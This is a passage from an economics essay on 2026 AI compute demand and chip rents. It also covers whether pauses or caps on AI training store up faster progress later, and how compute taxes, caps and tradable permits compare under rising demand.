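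Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's programmers would use if everyone who uses AI daily used as much as the heaviest users. Apple reportedly allows some engineers up to $300 of tokens a day. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. At these rates, the 47% of 30 million programmers who use AI daily would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With very long requests, the Blackwell chips could produce only about 500 million a second.

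The top of that range seems too high for demand at current prices. It assumes that about 14 million programmers each use $300 of tokens a day, which would cost their employers over $1 trillion in a working year. Apple's allowance is also a limit, and Epoch AI doesn't report what Apple's engineers spend on average.

### Why the growth rates differ

Figures for the annual growth of AI compute range from 2.5-fold to tenfold, mostly because they count different things.

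| What grew | Yearly factor | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | about 10 | Input and output, across models of every size |
| Agentic inference capacity, November 2026 | 4.6 | Long requests, for which memory and links between chips matter |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 | Dollars |
| Inference capacity, May 2026 | 3.4 | Tokens from one fixed model |
| Installed computing capacity since 2022 | about 3.3 | All chips in existence |
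| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 | Dollars |
| Compute capacity, November 2026 | 2.6 | Arithmetic at 8-bit precision |
| Chips sold per quarter since 2024 | about 2.5 | Computing power of new chips only |

The gap between 3.3 and 2.5 exists mostly because the total stock of AI chips and the sales that add to it can grow at different rates. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, when few AI chips existed, so the stock grew very fast. Sales have grown more slowly since, and the stock's growth rate gradually approaches that of sales. This probably also explains why the November figure for compute capacity is down to 2.6. Agentic capacity grew faster because newer chips also have better memory and links.

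Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the chip supply partly because they took a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years. Much of their growth could come from outbidding other users, such as smaller AI companies, without any increase in the chip supply. Their growing share shows that the leading developers value compute highly compared with other buyers, and Epoch AI considers them the most likely cause of the rise in rents.

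Supply responded, but too slowly to end the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much AI computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The cloud company CoreWeave had already raised prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and begun asking smaller customers for three-year contracts instead of one-year ones. The following spring, Bank of America's analysts expected demand for CoreWeave's services to exceed supply until at least 2029.

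### Memory, hoarding and borrowed money

Some of the rise in rents would have happened without any improvement in AI. High-bandwidth memory made up 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 and 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. When memory makes new chips more expensive, owners of old chips can charge more too. On Nebius' October price list, rents were up 17% to 21% for AI chips but about 41% for ordinary server memory.

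Hoarding has a similar effect. SemiAnalysis found that customers who held chips without a contract would not give them up, even after prices rose. A company may rationally pay to keep a chip it doesn't need this week because it fears it won't be able to get one next month. The price then includes a kind of insurance, and customers can buy more compute than they use.

Neither explanation works without higher demand. Higher memory prices alone would have reduced the number of chips sold, and buyers mainly have reason to hoard once they expect a shortage.

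The higher demand could have come from lenders becoming more willing to finance chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips, including $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Broadcom, which benefits when Google's TPUs sell, in effect helped Anthropic bid for them by promising to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stopped paying.

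The loan terms give an idea of how much this help was worth. Lenders charged 5.75% on $24 billion that Broadcom supported and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it did not. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would have cost about $660 million more a year. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter, so the saving is under 2% of its bill. The help would matter more if lenders would have refused to lend that much without it at any interest rate.

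Combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic also rose quickly, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). It grew faster than either company's compute spending, so investors' optimism cannot fully explain the demand for compute. That optimism still matters a good deal, because a company that buys compute to develop its next model is betting on revenue it doesn't yet have.

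Funding for compute could also run short. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending at five big cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Axios had reported that some such spending goes on leases and power contracts for later years, so it doesn't buy compute straight away. In October, investors sold AI shares heavily, and companies that rent out chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, had some of the steepest falls.

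Epoch AI doubts that financing will limit the leading developers in the near term. If it did, they would bid less for chips even though their algorithms and harnesses were as good as before.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Russian and Taiwanese coverage of the rising rents offered the Jevons paradox as an explanation. That explanation requires an elasticity of demand above 1. The best-known attempts to measure this elasticity use data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

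*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, calls overall demand inelastic. Businesses with important tasks kept using expensive models, while hobbyists moved to cheap ones. Taken at face value, the finding counts against felipecalerof's argument.

But expensive models are usually better, so their popularity doesn't show how customers would respond if the same model's price halved. The study also found some evidence of a Jevons effect among cheap, fast models, whose total use rose sharply as their prices fell. This comes closer to showing how demand responds to price, although those models may have improved at the same time.

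Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng took a more formal approach in 2025. For open models that several companies host, they regressed the logarithm of the tokens each host sold in a day on the logarithm of its posted input price. A coefficient of −2 would mean that a host with a 1% lower price sells about 2% more tokens. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) repeated the analysis with more detailed OpenRouter data.

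This design mostly measures competition between sellers. For example, ten hosts of one model might each sell 100 million tokens a day. If one cuts its price by 10%, its sales might rise to 150 million while the other nine fall to a combined 850 million. That host's own elasticity is about 5, but the market elasticity is zero because total use hasn't changed. Only the market elasticity matters for a tax on all compute, since customers can't escape it by changing host.

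Software, rather than the customer, does some of the switching. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenRouter can send a request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest. A large response to price may therefore reflect the routing software's settings.

Another problem is that posted prices can differ from what customers pay. As agents take a larger share of the traffic, discounts for cached text can lower what a customer pays per token while the posted price stays the same.

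### How much to credit to better methods

Without a reliable estimate of the elasticity, e, it is still possible to ask what each value would imply about 2026, using the earlier formula C = k p^(−e) A^(e−1). Take 2.6 as the year's growth in purchases of compute, C, from Epoch AI's figure for compute capacity, and 1.35 as the growth in the price, p, from the lower estimate for H100 rents. For efficiency, A, use Tadepalli's average of 2.5. The size of the market, k, must then have grown by a factor of

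2.6 × 1.35^e / 2.5^(e−1).

| Elasticity | Growth in demand for compute at a constant price | Part due to efficiency | Growth in the market, k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 times | 0.63 times | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | none | 3.5 times |
| 2 | 4.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |

With an elasticity of 2, efficiency accounts for more than half of the growth in demand (measured in logarithms). With an elasticity of 0.5, it reduces demand, and new uses have to make up the difference. If efficiency improved sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimate for training leading models, it would account for more than the entire rise at an elasticity of 2. The calculation is rough because it treats every chip as fully used, ignores the quotas and combines a year's growth in capacity with ten months' growth in rents.

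The timing suggests that k played a large role. Algorithms were improving quickly well before October 2025, while H100 rents were falling to their low. Steady efficiency gains cannot by themselves explain why rents then started rising, particularly as sales of new chips had been growing at a fairly steady rate since 2024.

Demand for agents did change at about that time. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in April 2026, according to The Decoder, and the Wall Street Journal attributes the shortage largely to agents that write software and do other work on their own. Harnesses and integration with firms' systems belong in k, because they turn a model into something that can finish a job. The models themselves also belong in k, and sales figures can't separate them from the harnesses, because a firm that pays for Claude Code is paying for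 both together.

On this evidence, cheaper computation probably accounts for less than half of the growth in demand in 2026, and new uses for the rest. Harnesses made some of those uses possible, but better models also contributed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributed most progress at the frontier to larger amounts of training compute. Some of the demand for chips in 2026 therefore came from models that developers could train only because they had already bought so many chips. A tax or cap that slowed training would weaken this source of growth, and willingness to pay would probably rise more slowly than it did in 2026.

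## Whether holding AI back stores up faster progress later

Suppose a government bans training runs larger than today's for one year and then lifts the ban. Chips and methods keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, a developer with the same budget can train a much more capable model than before, and the first new run may bring a year's worth of progress at once. This is an example of snapback, a burst of progress faster than the earlier trend after a restriction on AI ends.

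### A one-year ban in numbers

If chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of compute, the same budget buys 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times as much effective compute at the end of a one-year ban as at the start. Threefold is a common estimate for algorithms, and 1.4 is slightly above Epoch AI's historical rate for chips.

Without the ban, a developer with that budget would also have reached 4.2 by then. The ban makes the increase steeper, but no developer ends up at a higher level than they would have reached without it.

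If the ban slows progress in either chips or algorithms, the developer ends up with less effective compute than it would have had without the ban. Suppose chips improve only 1.2 times because fewer customers buy them, and algorithms improve only twofold because researchers cannot test ideas in large runs. The budget then buys 2.4 times as much effective compute. Without the ban, the developer would have passed that level after a little over seven months, so even after the leap it is almost five months behind.

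felipecalerof expects budgets to rise too, but they would probably have grown without a ban, so both paths should include that growth. Money could lift a developer above the original path only if it saved up during the ban and spent everything at once, and it would still have to find the chips.

These figures are based on the assumption that a developer can buy capability on the day the ban ends. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models capability as the result of accumulated research, so some of the time lost to a pause is never recovered. The model covers the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. This period lasts 18 months at full speed, a judgement Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute for research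 doubles the speed of research.

If a laboratory in this model pauses for the first 12 months, it resumes with four times as much compute. By Gan's formula, it then needs about 11 months for the work that would have taken 18. It reaches the last milestone about five months late instead of 12, and it never fully catches up with its original schedule.

### How the limit ends, and whether developers can catch up

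In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if either the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if developers can then catch up to roughly where they would have been without it. If a limit lasts and nobody can evade it, the size of the overhang makes no difference.

A limit could end suddenly if it had an expiry date, if a court struck it down or if the government became alarmed by a rival country's progress. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, thinks a sudden, complete end is unlikely because governments find it easier to pass rules than to repeal them. The coalition that won a temporary ban will still exist when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it will probably have less money and influence. His example is the moratorium on recombinant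 DNA experiments that the US National Academy of Sciences called for in 1974. Strict guidelines replaced it the next year, and the rules have remained tighter than they were before the moratorium.

That precedent may be a poor guide to a limit that competing governments adopt. If one country discovered that another was cheating, it could drop its own limit within days. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when it lifts. A cap on each company has the same effect, since it holds back only the leaders while the others catch up.

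Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models of what happens after a limit on AI ends. In one, an underlying curve of possible progress keeps rising during the limit, and developers jump back to it afterward. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a year's pause delays it by a year. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. It would help to know how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018.

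He expects catching up to be harder than the amount of available compute suggests, because each advance in AI helps produce the next. Better models bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and user data, and they help researchers do their work. A company that goes two years without a new model loses some of these benefits.

A developer may also need time to assemble the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that xAI built its Colossus cluster of more than 100,000 chips in 122 days, but that one to two years is more typical. Renting chips would be faster. According to Epoch AI, the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a rich developer could try to outbid other users. It could also move chips from serving its own customers to training. Snapback would therefore be quickest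 after a limit that applied only to training and left developers free to buy chips for inference.

### Whether scarcity leads to better methods

A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay suggested that a limit could eventually leave AI further ahead than it would have been without one. The limit would push developers towards efficient methods that they neglect while their compute is growing fast. If some of these methods also worked at large scale, developers would have better algorithms when the limit ended than they would otherwise have had.

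In the one-year example, chips improved 1.4 times, so the developer would end up ahead only if the ban sped up algorithmic progress to more than threefold. If the ban also slowed chip progress to 1.2 times, algorithms would have to improve more than 3.5-fold.

Stein-Perlman finds this implausible. Researchers who work on scaling up may not be able to switch easily to inventing algorithms, and he doubts that a lack of money holds algorithmic research back. He also asks why developers didn't make faster progress on algorithms before if they could have. The reader replied that developers do work on efficiency, but pursue modest improvements that are likely to succeed rather than radical ones that probably won't. The reader also conceded that most methods found under a limit might not scale, because nobody would be selecting for methods that do.

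The reader cited the slow move to less precise arithmetic, which saves compute, as one example of neglect. Chipmakers have since improved their support for it while developers' compute was growing fast, which supports Stein-Perlman's view. There is no comparable evidence about the radical ideas because few people have tried them.

### Pauses in other technologies

If pauses usually stored up progress, the history of other technologies should show it. Heninger looked for cases where steady growth paused for an outside reason, then rapidly returned to the old trend because of better inputs. He checked several hundred graphs, drawn from 135 entries in a database of costs and production and from 21 case studies by AI Impacts, and also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed. He reports finding no such cases.

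Heninger's closest match is the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very quickly for two years before stalling again just short of the old trend. Heninger points out that record attempts never attracted much money, and that someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner if more money had been at stake.

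Progress in optical cables fits the expected pattern better, but the delay had a technical cause. The fourth generation of cable took longer and brought a bigger gain because it needed three major design changes at once, while most generations needed only one. Records for particle accelerators also rose in bursts, whenever a new design replaced one that had reached its limits.

Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, is the clearest case of a ban that a government later reversed. Manufacturing improved during those years and producers abroad kept making alcohol, so costs might have dropped sharply when the ban ended. Heninger could not find usable price data. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign of a sudden fall in cost, but changed habits could also explain the decline.

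He adds an argument from nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules reversed the trend. People who want looser rules hope construction costs will fall tenfold, back to their 1960s level. Nobody expects the millionfold fall implied by extending the old trend to the present.

Readers of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* disputed several of these cases. One thought nuclear power was a good example of an overhang, because engineers have designed generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. This reader expected the industry to grow slowly after deregulation while it rebuilt its workforce, and then to catch up somewhat.

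Another proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which restricted battleships between the world wars. Aircraft kept improving while the treaty was in force, and the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly. Heninger checked the tonnage figures, which seemed to show an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He also concluded that the data were unreliable, in places by a factor of ten, and that a navy's size depends mostly on the threat of war. Another reader observed that the Americans would not have built so many carriers without a war to fight.

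The search is good evidence against treating snapback as the normal result of a pause, but weaker evidence about how often snapback follows a pause, since pauses imposed from outside are rare and Heninger discusses only a handful.

AI may also differ from these technologies. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' site argued that progress in other technologies usually depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend on compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not AI pauses. Jet engines fit this pattern, because they kept improving without demand from the builders of record cars, who bought almost none of them. But Heninger points out that AI developers are among the main buyers of graphics chips and the only buyers of Google's TPUs. A ban on all AI would remove the customers who pay for better chips. A limit on training alone would be closer to the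 jet engine case, because inference customers would keep paying for better chips.

### Less time when it matters most

Snapback matters for safety mainly because of when the fast period occurs. felipecalerof calls the range of capabilities just below the dangerous level, where preparation does the most good, the "critical window". In this window, alignment researchers have models similar enough to the dangerous ones to run useful experiments. For unemployment, the window might open when AI begins to displace workers and political support for helping them is strongest.

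A pause that ends before the critical window begins adds no time within it, and snapback, the faster progress that follows a pause, can shorten it. For a rough calculation using Gan's model, suppose the window is the second half of the capability scale, which a laboratory at full speed crosses in about three months.

| | First half of the scale | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18.0 months |
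| 12-month pause at the start | 21.1 months, including the pause | 2.1 months | 23.2 months |
| 12-month pause at the halfway point | 15.1 months | 13.5 months, including the pause | 28.6 months |

The early pause delays the end by five months but shortens the critical window by more than a quarter. The same pause at the halfway point makes the window more than four times as long.

Extra time in the window helps only if people use it well. In Gan's extreme case, where safety research achieves nothing, the early pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points from an assumed 75%, because the laboratory has a fairly safe model during the pause and spends less time with dangerous ones afterwards. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance. These results assume that the danger of advancing depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. If rapid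 advances are more dangerous per step, even the early pause could raise the risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also prefers a late pause. He judges by the interests of people alive today and finds that, under many assumptions, it is best to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly.

Because nobody can be sure when the critical window opens, felipecalerof prefers a slowdown that regulators can tighten or relax. A similar 2026 proposal, *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, would stretch the progress of 2025 over five to ten years. One reply was that the right rate of slowdown is as hard to find as the right moment to pause, and that a pause is simpler to enforce. felipecalerof accepts that a full pause could be right in some cases, for example if harm arrives suddenly and without warning signs.

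### A limit that gets cheaper to break

The overhang can cause problems while a limit is still in force. At the rates in the one-year example, a training run that costs $1 billion when the limit begins would cost about $240 million a year later and less than $800,000 after five years. At first only a few companies and governments could afford to break the limit, but eventually a small firm could.

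According to *The Closing Window* (2026), regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold at which they inspect training runs as algorithms improve, and dangerous runs would eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough for such a run, controlling compute would no longer work.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies the problem for a pause agreed between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later, the capability gap is the same, but the trailing country would need less than six months because its compute has kept growing. The leading country then has less time to notice and respond, so deterring a violation takes more monitoring. In Gan's central example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs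 more than the agreement is worth to at least one side.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan assumed these costs and benefits, so the dates are only illustrative. Even 32 months is well short of the five-year US-China pause that the AI Futures Project has outlined.

If breaking a government's limit became too cheap, the government could let capabilities rise faster or try to slow the inputs to AI progress. felipecalerof thinks slowing the inputs would be very costly, since it might mean stopping the construction of chip factories or restricting what academics may research.

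### How an overhang can decay

The overhang may not grow at its full rate for the whole length of a limit. A six-month pause would leave hardware progress untouched, but one of felipecalerof's two caveats is that a restriction lasting years would slow it by weakening demand for chips. How much this slowdown matters depends on what happens to algorithms. The table extends the earlier example to five years, again with a fixed budget.

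| What the restriction slows | Yearly gain from chips | Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 times | 3 times | about 1,300 times |
| Chips only | 1.2 times | 3 times | about 600 times |
| Algorithms only | 1.4 times | 2 times | about 170 times |
| Both | 1.2 times | 2 times | about 80 times |

Halving the yearly improvement in chips roughly halves the overhang, while slowing algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year divides it by more than seven. Weaker demand for chips would therefore reduce the overhang, but most of it would remain unless the restriction also slowed research.

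Whether a cap on compute would do that is uncertain. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations, counts how many needed less compute than various possible caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But an idea that takes little compute to develop may be useful only in a large model. felipecalerof gives the example of reasoning, which would not have worked in a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, however much compute went into researching it.

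felipecalerof's other caveat is that chips are scarce. Waiting customers would take any chips that a restriction on training freed, which would limit the overhang in physical compute. Methods would still improve, so each chip could do more when the restriction ended. felipecalerof is not confident about either caveat, because both depend on how chipmakers and cloud companies would respond.

Progress might also slow for reasons unrelated to the limit, for instance because good ideas become harder to find or larger training runs become impractical. A government that kept its limit until then could lift it without causing a burst of catch-up progress.

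### A limit that rises every year

Stein-Perlman advises governments to plan for what follows a ceiling on training compute, and suggests raising the ceiling gradually. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Nardo (2023) proposed letting the largest permitted training run grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. That is a factor of 1.58 each year, or a hundredfold in ten years. Training runs were then growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2.

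The limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and reaches 6.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026. Nardo estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under the limit, OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029. Readers of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* asked what overhang would be available to anyone who bypassed the limit, and whether the world might already have enough compute for dangerous AI.

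One commenter argued that the limit should rise slightly faster than chips improve, because otherwise a large overhang persists and someone can rush ahead. Another pointed out that the limit already does, since Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip manufacturing, implies a doubling only every two years. But the margin is small. GPT-4 took about 18 times as much compute as the target allowed in 2023, and if compute per dollar followed Moore's law and budgets stayed the same, the limit would need about 25 years to close a gap that size.

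That calculation ignores algorithms, but Nardo's definition includes them. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a result by some factor, regulators would multiply the compute of any run using it by that factor. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the permitted number of physical operations would have to fall by nearly half each year. Developers with a fixed budget could afford 4.2 times as much effective compute each year but use only 1.58 times as much, so the gap between what they could afford and what they could use would grow about 2.7-fold a year. If regulators counted only physical operations, the gap would slowly close, but the effective compute of the largest permitted run would grow almost fivefold a year.

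## How a tax and a cap behave when demand rises

A tax or cap that the government sets once and leaves alone is a better starting point than Nardo's limit on training runs because it is simpler. Nardo's limit would rise by the same percentage every year, whatever happened to demand.

Suppose buyers will take C units of compute a year at a price of

P = 100 − C,

and suppliers will provide any quantity at 20 a unit. With no restriction, buyers take 80 units. A tax of 30 a unit raises the price to 50, so they take 50. A cap of 50 units has the same effect. The last permitted unit is then worth 50 and costs 20 to supply, so the scarcity rent is 30. Both policies prevent 30 purchases that would have been worth 15 more than they cost, on average, so the deadweight loss is 450.

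Then AI improves, and every unit becomes worth 40 more to its buyer, so that P = 140 − C.

| | Before the rise | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 80 units | 120 units |
| Tax of 30 | 50 units, loss 450 | 90 units, loss 450 |
| Cap of 50 | 50 units, rent 30 each, loss 450 | 50 units, rent 70 each, loss 2,450 |

As in the lorry market, only the cap's loss grows, because the cap now prevents 70 purchases, each worth on average 35 more than it would cost. Demand at the supply price rose by half, but the loss rose more than fivefold because it grows with the square of the rent.

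Under the tax, buyers use 30 fewer units than they would without it, both before and after demand rises. That is 38% of the old market and 25% of the new one. Under the cap, the gap grows from 30 units to 70. So felipecalerof's claim holds in this market if "shrinks" means relative to the size of the market.

### Counting the harm

As with the lorries, the better policy depends on how harm grows with use. Suppose each unit of compute does 30 of harm to third parties, bringing its full cost to 50. A unit is then worth having if its buyer values it at 50 or more, and the tax leads buyers to buy only those units. After demand rises, 90 units are worth having, but the cap blocks 40 of them. The net benefit of the blocked units would have fallen steadily from 40 for the first to zero for the last, so the cap forgoes a total of 800.

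Now suppose the first 50 units are harmless and every further unit does harm of 100. Under the tax, buyers buy 40 units beyond those 50. These 40 units are worth 2,000 more to buyers than they cost to supply, but they do 4,000 of harm, so the cap is the better policy in this case.

The government could also have kept compute at the threshold by raising the tax from 30 to 70 as soon as demand rose, so the mistake is leaving the tax at 30. A cap of 50 can also become too strict. Once demand rises past P = 170 − C, the scarcity rent exceeds 100, and some units beyond the threshold are worth more than the harm they do. If the harm is a catastrophe, no plausible rise in demand would be large enough for this to happen.

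In some markets, there may be no tax rate that guarantees the taxed activity stays below a threshold. *General Equilibrium Theory for Climate Change* (2023) gives an example where one emissions tax is compatible with several levels of emissions. The same could happen in AI if each developer's willingness to pay for compute depends on how much its rivals are buying. One tax rate might then be consistent with either low compute purchases or a race to buy more.

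### Weitzman's rule

These two cases are the extremes of a general result from 1974. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considered a government that must fix a price or a quantity before it knows how costly compliance will be. In a compute market, the cost of restraint is the value that buyers lose when they give up a unit, so an unexpected rise in demand is an unexpected rise in that cost. In notation close to that of Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, his formula is

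Δ = (σ² / 2c²)(c − b).

Δ is the expected advantage of a tax over a cap, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about demand. The cost of giving up one more unit rises by c with each unit given up, and the harm from using one more unit rises by b with each unit used. If b is greater than c, Δ is negative and a cap is better.

In the example, c is 1. Every unit does harm of 30, so b is 0, and an error of 40 gives Δ = 1,600/2 = 800, the gain forgone under the cap. The next table uses the same error, but harm rises with use, starting from 30 at the fiftieth unit. Losses are shortfalls from the best possible outcome.

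| Rise in harm with each extra unit | Best use after demand rises | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 units | 0 | 800 |
| 1 | 70 units | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 60 units | 1,800 | 200 |

A threshold, where harm rises almost vertically, is the extreme case of this pattern. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, since some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price per flight would be worse, because too few planes might turn up.

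Weitzman's formula slightly exaggerates the case for a tax over a cap, because it assumes the regulator orders firms to use a set quantity, while a cap only forbids them to use more. Suppose harm is a steady 30 per unit and demand falls by 40 instead of rising. Firms would use 40 units under the cap, with a loss of 450, but 50 units under an order, with a loss of 800.

Uncertainty about harm does not appear in the formula because it hurts both policies equally. Weitzman makes an exception for cases where harm and the cost of restraint rise together, and this exception could decide whether a tax or a cap is better for AI. Suppose the improvement that makes each unit worth 40 more also raises the harm it does from 30 to 60. The best level of use is then 60 units. The tax allows 90 units and loses 450 compared with that level, while the cap allows 50 units and loses 50. If every unit does the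 same harm, the tax does worse than the cap once harm per unit rises by more than half as much as willingness to pay.

Pizer and Prest remark that this correlation between demand and harm is important in theory, but that nobody had shown it to matter in practice. They were writing mainly about pollution, where a tonne of sulphur dioxide doesn't become more poisonous when factories want to emit more of it. But a model that gets better at finding software flaws is worth more to both security firms and criminals. If capability drives both demand and danger, then under a tax, buyers will use more compute just when its use is more dangerous.

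Weitzman's result also concerns surprises, because, as he points out, a government with complete knowledge could get the same outcome from either instrument. felipecalerof expects willingness to pay to rise, and a government that shares this expectation can plan for it. But it would have trouble predicting the size of the change, or even its direction, because both depend on an elasticity that nobody has measured reliably.

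*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that when harm crosses borders, each jurisdiction should still choose between a tax and a cap by comparing its own two slopes. That result requires the jurisdictions' uncertainties to be independent. In AI they probably are not, since a better model or harness tends to raise demand in many countries at once.

### Who gets the permitted units

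A cap on total compute doesn't settle who may use the permitted units. Suppose two firms have demand curves P = 100 − C and P = 60 − C, and the government caps each at 30 units. The last unit is worth 70 to the first firm and 30 to the second. If the firms may trade permits, the second sells 20 to the first. The first firm then uses 50 units and the second uses 10, and the last unit is worth 50 to each. Those 20 units are worth a total of 400 more to the first firm than to the second. Compute itself costs 20 per unit, so a permit sells for the remaining 30.

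A tax of 30 would have produced the same split. Hsu explains in *Prices versus quantities* that pollution taxes and tradable permits both put a price on each unit of pollution and leave the reductions to whoever can make them most cheaply. The objection by felipecalerof that a cap might allocate compute arbitrarily therefore applies to caps without trading.

Trading does not solve the problem of growing demand. Before trade, the two caps cause a deadweight loss of 1,300. Trade removes 400 of it, and the other 900 comes from the caps' combined limit. If demand then rises by 40 at both firms, trade still removes 400, but the loss from the combined limit grows to 4,900.

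The government also has to decide who gets the permits first. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes two common ways of giving them away. Grandfathering gives each firm permits for a fraction of its past use, which favours established companies. Benchmarking multiplies a firm's current output by a standard allowance per unit. A steelmaker that doubles production gets twice the permits, so benchmarking on its own doesn't fix the total. Applied to AI, it would still reward firms that save compute, but it would let total use grow with demand, as a tax does, and so would do little to keep use below a threshold.

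felipecalerof has a further objection to trading, which is that compute is not fungible in the way carbon is. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a firm emits it, but an operation used for frontier AI research may do more harm than one at a start-up. If each of the 20 traded units does 30 more harm at the first firm than it would have done at the second, the trade does 600 of harm for a gain of 400. A tax at a single rate causes the same shift. Separate permits or tax rates for separate uses would avoid it, but firms would then have a reason to relabel what they do.

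Trading also sends compute to whoever can pay the most, who may not be whoever needs it most. Weitzman's *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* found that prices generally do better than crude rationing when needs differ widely or incomes are fairly equal. Needs for compute certainly differ, but a university laboratory's budget is far smaller than OpenAI's.

### Price ceilings and moving limits

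A government unsure which kind of harm it faces can combine a tax and a cap. Suppose it issues 50 permits a year and promises to sell more at a price of 50 each. At first permits trade at 30, so nobody takes up the offer. After demand rises, the price would reach 70 without these extra sales, so firms buy 20 more permits from the government and use 70 units.

| After the rise in demand | Units used | Net loss if every unit does harm of 30 | Net loss if each unit beyond 50 does harm of 100 |
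|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 30 | 90 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 50 permits, ceiling of 50 | 70 | 200 | 800 |
| Cap of 50 | 50 | 800 | 0 |

The ceiling is never the best of the three, but it avoids the worst mistake in either case.

felipecalerof prefers the opposite arrangement, a tax with a hard cap above it. A tax of 30 with a cap of 70 also gives 70 units in this market. The two designs part ways if demand rises again, to P = 180 − C. Firms with a price ceiling then use 110 units, while firms under the capped tax stay at 70. A price ceiling protects buyers from a high price, and a cap protects everyone else from a high quantity.

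In another paper, Weitzman treats fixed prices and fixed quantities as special cases of a payment schedule that depends on what the firm does. For the threshold harm, the government could charge nothing for the first 50 units in the market and 100 for each additional unit. With demand at 140 − C, buyers would stop at 50. If demand rose to 190 − C, they would use 70, and the extra 20 would be worth the harm. The government would need to know the harm but not the demand. Pizer and Prest mention a related idea, setting the price only after firms report their total emissions, but note that no one has seen such a policy in practice.

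If a government forecasts demand correctly, it can schedule a rising tax that has the same effect as a fixed cap, or a rising cap that has the same effect as a fixed tax. Suppose it expects demand to rise by 10 a year for four years, from 100 − C to 140 − C. Raising the tax by 10 a year, from 30 to 70, would hold use at 50. Raising the cap by 10 units a year, from 50 to 90, would hold the rent at 30.

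If demand instead rises by 20 a year, it reaches 180 − C. Buyers then use 90 units under the scheduled tax, not the 50 the government planned, and the rent under the scheduled cap is 70, not 30. If demand doesn't rise at all, the scheduled tax cuts use to 10 units and the cap has no effect. A schedule adjusts only for the growth the government expected, so Weitzman's problem remains when demand grows faster or slower than that.

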